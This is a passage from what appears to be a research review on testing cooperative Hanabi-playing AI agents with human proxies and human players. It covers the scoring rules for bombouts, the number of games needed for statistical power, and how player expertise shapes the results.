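Fukushima and Puphal's comparison of people and off-belief agents may explain why an agent that has never seen a human game does so well. In situations where both groups rely on conventions, people were not significantly closer to level 5 than to level 2. Most of the difference between people and the agents lay in hints that point to one card but mean another, which no off-belief level learned to use as people do. Such plays make up about 2% of plays in the public games, so missing them should lower an agent's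 score only slightly.

We can't tell from the three-player results whether off-belief learning would win again, because Dizdarević and colleagues had no three-player version to test. Among the other trained agents, HDR-IPPO, which uses human data, has a small lead of 1.2 points over other-play. BR-BC drops below other-play, perhaps because its clone plays so badly in teams of three that the agent gets little useful practice. The three-player test also includes games in which the agent fills two of the three seats, so part of each score reflects how well the agent plays with a copy of itself.

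The language model DeepSeek-R1 has the highest three-player scores apart from the agents with full data, but it played only 100 games, too few to show whether it is better than HDR-IPPO. The rules the paper prints for it also list three hint tokens and eight lives, instead of eight hint tokens and three lives. DeepSeek-R1 dates from early 2025, so newer models may do much better.

Predicting human moves and playing well with the proxies are quite different skills. The clone trained on the public two-player games predicts 46% of moves in unseen games, more than any other agent with the same data, but averages 2.12 points with the proxies. BR-BC predicts 25% of moves but averages 19.41 points.

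### Weak baselines and later papers

Some of the lower scores may reflect how Dizdarević and colleagues built the agents. Their other-play, self-play and BR-BC agents use networks without memory, unlike the other-play bots that people played with. They trained Fictitious Co-Play only once, with a population of the same kind of self-play agent. The other-play score of 13.91 therefore comes from one simple version of the method.

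Two later papers suggest that these methods can do better. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) studied a training bonus for keeping an agent's moves random. They proved that, for an idealized learner, a large enough bonus makes every run reach the same policy, which treats all symmetric options alike. In Hanabi, they trained ordinary IPPO agents with memory and a bonus weight of 0.05, then had each agent always make its most likely move. These agents beat all earlier specialized methods in cross-play between runs. The challenge's self-play agent had no memory and a bonus weight of 0.01, so its score of 10.16 probably understates what plain self-play can do.

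In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) trained other-play agents for Yokai, another cooperative game. Networks with memory did much better than those without. The researchers also varied implementation details such as learning rates and network sizes. Agents from different implementations scored 4.85 together, almost the same as the 4.89 scored by agents from one implementation. This makes cross-play between runs a more credible test of whether agents can cooperate when their programmers agree on a method, but the test doesn't involve human-like partners.

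Both papers cite the challenge, but their main results come from cross-play between trained agents, not from games with the challenge's proxies. Fukushima and Puphal use the challenge's public games.

### From 23.19 with a clone to 16.73 with people

Hu and colleagues' version of BR-BC is the only Hanabi agent with published average scores both with people and with the clone of human players it trained with. It averaged 23.19 with the clone and 16.73 with the 56 testers. The 95% interval for this 6.5-point drop is about 4 to 9, so it isn't just noise. BR-BC may have overfitted to the clone, the testers may have been weaker or more varied than the clone, and they may have changed how they played with an unfamiliar partner.

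Differences in skill probably explain part of the drop. Pairs of people in the training data averaged 15.88 points, while the clone averaged 19.72 with its own copy, so replacing two people with two clones added 3.8 points. If each replacement accounted for half of that gain, replacing the clone with a person would lower the score by about two points, leaving 4.5 points of the drop unexplained. This estimate is rough because the testers weren't sampled from the people in the data. Excluding the two newcomers, who scored zero with BR-BC, raises the average only to 17.35.

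Overfitting is harder to measure. One could pair BR-BC with a second clone trained on different games from the same site, which would share people's habits but not the first clone's quirks. The challenge comes close to this. Its full-data BR-BC, trained with one model of hanab.live players, scored 22.59 with the proxies, which are separately trained networks. That is only 0.2 below the proxies' scores with each other, so BR-BC can't have depended much on the quirks of one network. But the models all learned from the same games and may share errors, which a best response could exploit without losing points in this test.

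The experts who played repeatedly with BR-BC averaged 21.21, two points below its score with the clone. The expert testers, who played a single game with it, averaged 16.93. If the two groups were equally good, practice with the agent closed most of the gap between the testers' average and the agent's score with the clone. However, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about 2.5, and the first group also knew which agent they were playing with and earned money for each point. The 21.21 average also does not show that overfitting is harmless, because experts are stronger players than the clone and could make up for some of the agent's odd moves.

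Adapting within a first game could also hurt, because a person who sees a few senseless hints may stop trusting the sensible ones. In logs of games with Eger and colleagues' three hand-written agents, Fukushima and colleagues found that people took similar risks with all three, although their plays failed far more often with the least helpful one. This is some evidence that people didn't become much more cautious with a worse partner. But the median participant played only two games, and the hints also affect which risks are available.

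Most of the drop probably comes from games that bombed out. BR-BC's average and standard error are consistent with at most 13 of its 56 games with testers ending that way, and 13 such games would account for about five of the 6.5 points. A breakdown of the lost lives would therefore separate the causes better than the average scores can. A life lost on a card that BR-BC had just hinted suggests a misunderstanding, whereas a player who gambles on an unhinted card may just be reckless.

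### The case for proxies

Proxies are cheaper than human testers, which makes it practical to run more games. The testers received at least $40 in gift cards for three games, so 1,000 games at that rate would cost over $13,000. Scores with BR-BC had a standard deviation of about 9.5 points across testers, which gives a standard error of 1.3 for 56 games and 0.3 for 1,000. Proxies also stay the same from year to year, so labs can compare agents without wondering whether one lab recruited better players.

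Proxies can be useful even if their scores are wrong, provided that they rank agents in the right order. The one encouraging case so far is the comparison between off-belief and other-play agents. Off-belief agents scored over seven points higher than other-play agents with both the Board Game Arena clone and the challenge's proxies, and they also scored higher with people in the 241-player study. No experiment has tested off-belief learning and BR-BC with the same people, so the challenge's comparison between those two lacks similar support.

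### What proxies leave out

Playing many games reduces random error but doesn't correct for a stand-in that plays unlike most people. Level-4 off-belief agents averaged about 16 points with the Board Game Arena clone and 21.04 with the proxies, so the choice of stand-in changed the score by about five points. Games with the clone that didn't bomb out averaged about 21.5, so much of the difference may come from how often each model bombs out. The proxies rarely bomb out with each other and are probably steadier than most people.

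They are also less varied. The two-player proxies cooperate smoothly with each other and with both original clones, and Dizdarević and colleagues take this as a sign that their strategies are compatible. An agent tested on the benchmark therefore meets roughly the same partner in all 1,000 games. It could do well in those games and still fail with a beginner or with someone who learned different conventions. Fukushima and Puphal write that even the ordinary hanab.live games show "taught play, not typical human play."

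A proxy's network remembers earlier moves, so it can respond to what has happened in the current game. Dizdarević and colleagues suggest that this lets it take account of a partner with different conventions. But the training games paired people who followed the same system, so there is little reason to expect a human-like response to a partner who follows another. The proxy also starts every game afresh, whereas the experts in the repeated games could learn how each agent played. Finally, a proxy doesn't like or dislike its partners, so its scores can't show which agent people would prefer. In 2021, people clearly preferred one of Siu and colleagues' two agents, although they scored about as well with the other.

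An experiment could check the proxies by testing the same agents with both proxies and people. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) does this in Overcooked, where each participant plays 35 one-minute games with agents from seven methods, and the same methods also play with human proxies. Hanabi games take much longer, but people have already played with and rated the eight agents in the 241-player study. Running those agents through the challenge would show whether they rank the same with the proxies as they did with people.

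## How sample size, scoring rule and expertise differ across the studies

The experiments with real people are much smaller than tests with models of human players, which can play thousands of games under fixed rules. The experiments with people also differ in who played, how often, and how the researchers counted points. Hu and colleagues ran the 2020 and 2022 experiments in the table, and Siu and colleagues ran the 2021 and 2025 ones.

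| Year | Partners | Players | Games per player | What players knew | Same decks for each partner | Score after bombing out | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Other-play bot, self-play bot | 20 from a board game club | 1 with each | Nothing about either bot | Yes | Points kept | None |
| 2021 | Other-play bot, SmartBot | 29 adults, mostly experienced | 3 with each | Not which bot was which | No | No separate rule stated | 12 statements after each game, 8 comparisons |
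| 2022, testers | BR-BC, piKL3, human expert | 56 from forums, social media and Discord | 1 with each | Not who or what the partner was | Not reported | 0 | None |
| 2022, experts | BR-BC, piKL3 | Experts, number not reported | Up to 20 in total | Which agent they had | Not reported | 0 | None |
| 2025 | 8 agents, 2 per player | 241 from an MIT subject pool and university mailing lists | 4 with each, the first for practice | Only "first bot" and "second bot" | Not reported | No separate rule stated | 8 statements per agent, 7 comparisons |

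The number of games per player affects what a score measures. In the 2020 study, and for the 56 testers in the 2022 study, every game was a person's first with that partner. In the 2025 study, people already had some idea of how the agent played by the time they reached the games that counted.

The timing of ratings also differs across the studies. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* has one questionnaire for how cooperative a partner seems in a single interaction and another for the sense of being a team, which can build up over repeated interactions. Players in 2021 gave ratings after every game, so their ratings include more first impressions than the 2025 ones.

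### Eighteen points or none

A team that loses its last life at 18 points scores 18 in the 2020 experiment and 0 in both 2022 experiments. Hu and colleagues warn in their 2022 paper against comparing its scores with those from 2020, because the scoring rules and the players were different.

The scoring rule in the 2021 and 2025 studies is less clear. In both papers, Siu and colleagues define the score as the sum of the top cards of the five stacks, with no exception for teams that lose all their lives. Read literally, this definition means those teams kept their points. The 2021 game software is also some evidence, since Siu and colleagues adapted it from the same source that Hu and colleagues had used in 2020.

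The 2021 paper reads most naturally as letting teams keep their points after a bombout, but one result makes this less certain. A participant scored 57 points more over three games with SmartBot than with the other-play bot. Three perfect games are worth 75 points, so this person scored at most 18 with the other-play bot, an average of six per game. That is very low if teams keep their points, but if a bombout scores zero, two bombouts and one ordinary game would be enough to produce it.

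The rule can also change how people play. Suppose it is the last turn of the game, your team has 18 points and one life, and you hold a card that might be playable. If the team keeps its points, you lose nothing by trying. Under the zero rule, you gain one point with probability $p$ and lose 18 with probability $1-p$, so you should play the card only if

$$p > 18(1-p), \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{18}{19} \approx 0.95.$$

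People can adjust to the scoring rule only if they know it, and Hu and colleagues don't report whether they explained it to the 2020 players. They do mention that an agent in training normally loses its current score when it runs out of lives. The other-play bot had therefore probably learned to avoid late risks that carried no penalty in the test with people.

### Why the zero rule adds noise

Multiplying a standard error by the square root of the number of games gives the standard deviation, the typical spread of single-game scores around the average. This is $1.23 \times \sqrt{20} \approx 5.5$ points for the other-play bot in 2020 and $1.28 \times \sqrt{56} \approx 9.6$ points for piKL3 with the 56 testers.

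The scoring rule alone could produce a gap this large. In 2020, 11 of the 20 games with the other-play bot didn't bomb out. If those 11 games averaged 20 points, the other nine would have averaged about 10.6, since the overall average was 15.75. Scoring those nine as zero would lower the average to 11 and raise the standard deviation to about 10.

More generally, if a share $q$ of games bombs out and the rest average $\mu$ points with variance $\sigma_s^2$, the variance under the zero rule is

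$$(1-q)\,\sigma_s^2 + q(1-q)\,\mu^2.$$

The gap between games that bomb out and games that don't usually accounts for most of the variance in scores. If one game in four bombed out and scored zero, and every other game ended at exactly 22 points, the standard deviation would be 9.5.

The spread of scores depends on the players' expertise too. The experts who played repeatedly in 2022 also scored zero whenever they lost all their lives, but their scores had a standard deviation of only about 6, presumably because this rarely happened.

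### How many games a comparison needs

Researchers usually want an experiment to have 80% power, meaning that it would detect a real difference of a given size four times in five. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with independent games, the number of games needed per agent is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of single games and $\delta$ is the true difference. The 1.96 is how many standard errors a result must be from zero to count as significant, and the 0.84 is the extra margin that gets 80% of experiments past that line. Halving the difference you want to detect quadruples the number of games.

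| Source of the noise estimate | Standard deviation | Games per agent for a 3-point difference | For a 1-point difference | Games per agent played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, other-play bot | 5.5 | 53 | 475 | 20 |
| 2022 testers, piKL3 | 9.6 | 160 | 1,440 | 56 |
| 2022 experts, both agents | 5.9 | 60 | 540 | 111 and 113 |

By this standard, only the repeated games with experts were numerous enough to detect a three-point difference, and no experiment had nearly enough games to detect a one-point difference. The 2020 experiment could detect a difference with so few games because its two bots were 6.6 points apart, and detecting a gap that large takes only about 11 games per bot at that level of noise.

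The experts scored about one point higher with piKL3 than with BR-BC. If that is the true difference, an experiment of this size had only about a 25% chance of producing a statistically significant result. Such a result would also have required an observed lead of at least 1.5 points, which would have exaggerated piKL3's advantage.

Detecting a one-point difference between two agents with players like the 56 testers would take 1,440 people if each played once with each agent. Giving each person a $40 gift card would cost over $57,000.

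The zero rule can make an experiment less sensitive, but it can also make it more sensitive by magnifying the difference between agents. Suppose surviving teams average 22 points with a standard deviation of 3, and other teams have an average of 12 points when they lose their last life, with a standard deviation of 5. An agent that reduces bombouts from 25% to 15% of games then averages 2.2 points more under the zero rule, but only 1 point more if teams keep their score. Detecting the improvement takes about 270 games per agent under the zero rule and 440 without it.

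Now suppose the new agent bombs out as often as the old one but scores one point more in every game that doesn't bomb out. The average gain is 0.75 points under either rule, but detecting it takes about 2,840 games per agent under the zero rule and 940 without it. Average scores under the zero rule therefore make it especially hard to recognize an agent that turns good games into perfect ones, as piKL3 may do with experts. Reporting the bombout rate separately from the average score of the other games would make both kinds of improvement easier to detect.

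### Matching decks and players

Some of the noise comes from the shuffle and from the players' skill. If two agents meet the same decks or the same people, an easy deck or a strong player raises both scores. With a correlation of $\rho$ between the paired scores, the variance of their difference is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$ instead of $2\sigma^2$, and the required number of games falls to

$$n_{\text{paired}} = n(1-\rho).$$

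At $\rho = 0.3$, the number of games needed per agent falls from 160 to 112, or from 1,440 to about 1,010. This reduction is useful, but the experiments so far are still too small to detect a one-point difference reliably.

The 2020 design matched decks and people across the two bots, so differences in skill and deck difficulty cancel when you subtract one bot's average from the other's. The standard error of each average still includes those differences. Combining the two standard errors as if the games were unrelated gives a standard error of 1.7 points for the difference between the bots, which is probably too high.

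Hu and colleagues gave each deck to two different people, which avoids the risk that someone who plays a deck twice may remember the cards. Researchers could also recolor the deck before the same person plays it again. Because Hanabi's colors are interchangeable, the deck would be just as hard, but the player would be less likely to recognize it.

In their 2021 study, Siu and colleagues could have matched the decks across the two bots without limiting themselves to a few decks, since each pair of games can use a new one. Every participant played with both bots, so differences in skill between participants cancel out when the bots are compared. In the 2025 study, each person played with only two of the eight agents, so comparisons between agents depend partly on who happened to play with which.

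### Many games from few people

As with the experts' repeated games in 2022, extra games from the same people can't average out the differences between them. If $k$ people each play $m$ games and two games by the same person have a correlation of $\rho$, the games are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. When everyone plays with both agents, the same formula applies to pairs of games, one with each agent, and $\rho$ measures how consistently a person does better with one agent than with the other.

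Suppose 20 people each play ten such pairs, and $\rho$ is 0.2. The 200 pairs then carry as much information as about 71 independent ones. Another ten pairs from each person would raise this only to 83, while ten pairs each from 20 new people would raise it to 143. Researchers who can run another 200 pairs of games should therefore recruit new players.

The logs of games with Eger and colleagues' hand-written agents are an extreme case. They contain 2,040 games by 228 people, but two of those people made 53% of the human plays. If every play counts equally and people differ a lot from each other, the average is about as uncertain as one from seven people who contributed equally. (This assumes that the two made the same number of plays and that the rest divided the remainder evenly. Any other division makes the number smaller.)

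To deal with this, Fukushima and colleagues also report results that give each person equal weight, and they calculate confidence intervals by resampling people instead of single plays. The logs have another weakness for comparing agents. The software drew an agent at random for every game, and since most people played few games, 122 of the 228 played with only one of the three agents and only 48 played with all three.

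### What "expert" means

In the 2021 study, participants counted as experts if they rated their experience above 5 out of 7. Testers in the 2022 study chose one of four categories, from newcomers who had just learned the rules to experts who had played extensively. The human experts they were matched with had all played for more than 500 hours.

The 500-hour requirement is strict. At the testers' pace of three games in 45 to 60 minutes, it amounts to 1,500 to 2,000 games. A person who has played 50 games with friends could reasonably call themselves experienced, and might rate themselves 6 out of 7 if nobody they know plays more. Someone who reads strategy discussions every week might choose 5 because they know how much better the best players are.

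Self-rated experience was also only weakly correlated with score. Across both bots in 2021, the correlation was 0.214, which accounts for less than 5% of the variation. The luck of the shuffle and a partner that didn't respond to good play would both weaken the correlation, even if the ratings were accurate. Siu and colleagues point out that individual skill is hard to rate in Hanabi because results depend heavily on the team.

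All these labels combine skill with membership of a community that shares conventions, and the two should affect play with an agent differently. Skill, such as remembering old hints, calculating which cards remain and knowing when a risk is worth taking, should help with almost any partner. Membership helps when playing with other members but can hurt with everyone else.

The experts recruited in 2022 probably had both skill and knowledge of the community's conventions. Someone who has played for ten years with the same family may be just as skilled but know none of those conventions, and a newcomer who has studied a published guide may know them but still make basic mistakes. None of the five experiments separates these cases. Asking players how long they have played, which conventions they use and what a few sample hints mean to them would help distinguish them.

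An agent's value depends on who else is available to play with. Community members can find partners who share their conventions, but a beginner may do better with an agent than with an expert whose hints they misread, as the 2022 scores suggest. A sample with many experts can therefore make an agent look less useful than it would be to novices.

The mix of players recruited can reverse the overall result. Experts made up a quarter of the 56 testers, and piKL3 finished 2.6 points ahead of the human experts. If 19 of every 29 testers had been experts, as in the 2021 study, the same group averages would put the human experts 0.9 points ahead. The order changes when experts make up about 55% of the sample, but the exact percentage means little because the two studies define experts differently and the group averages are noisy.

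Expert-heavy samples may also overstate the problems caused by unfamiliar conventions. In the 2021 study, it was mainly experienced players who rated the other-play bot below SmartBot after each game. If most eventual users are casual players, an average over 19 experts and 10 others gives too much weight to a problem many of those users would hardly notice.

Testing with experts can also overstate how well an agent would score with novices, because experts can make up for its odd moves.

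Experts still appeal to researchers because their scores vary less. At the noise levels above, measuring a three-point difference takes about 60 games per agent with the experts who played repeatedly and about 160 with the mixed group of testers. It would take about 200 with beginners alone, because their scores with the two agents had a standard deviation of more than 10 points.
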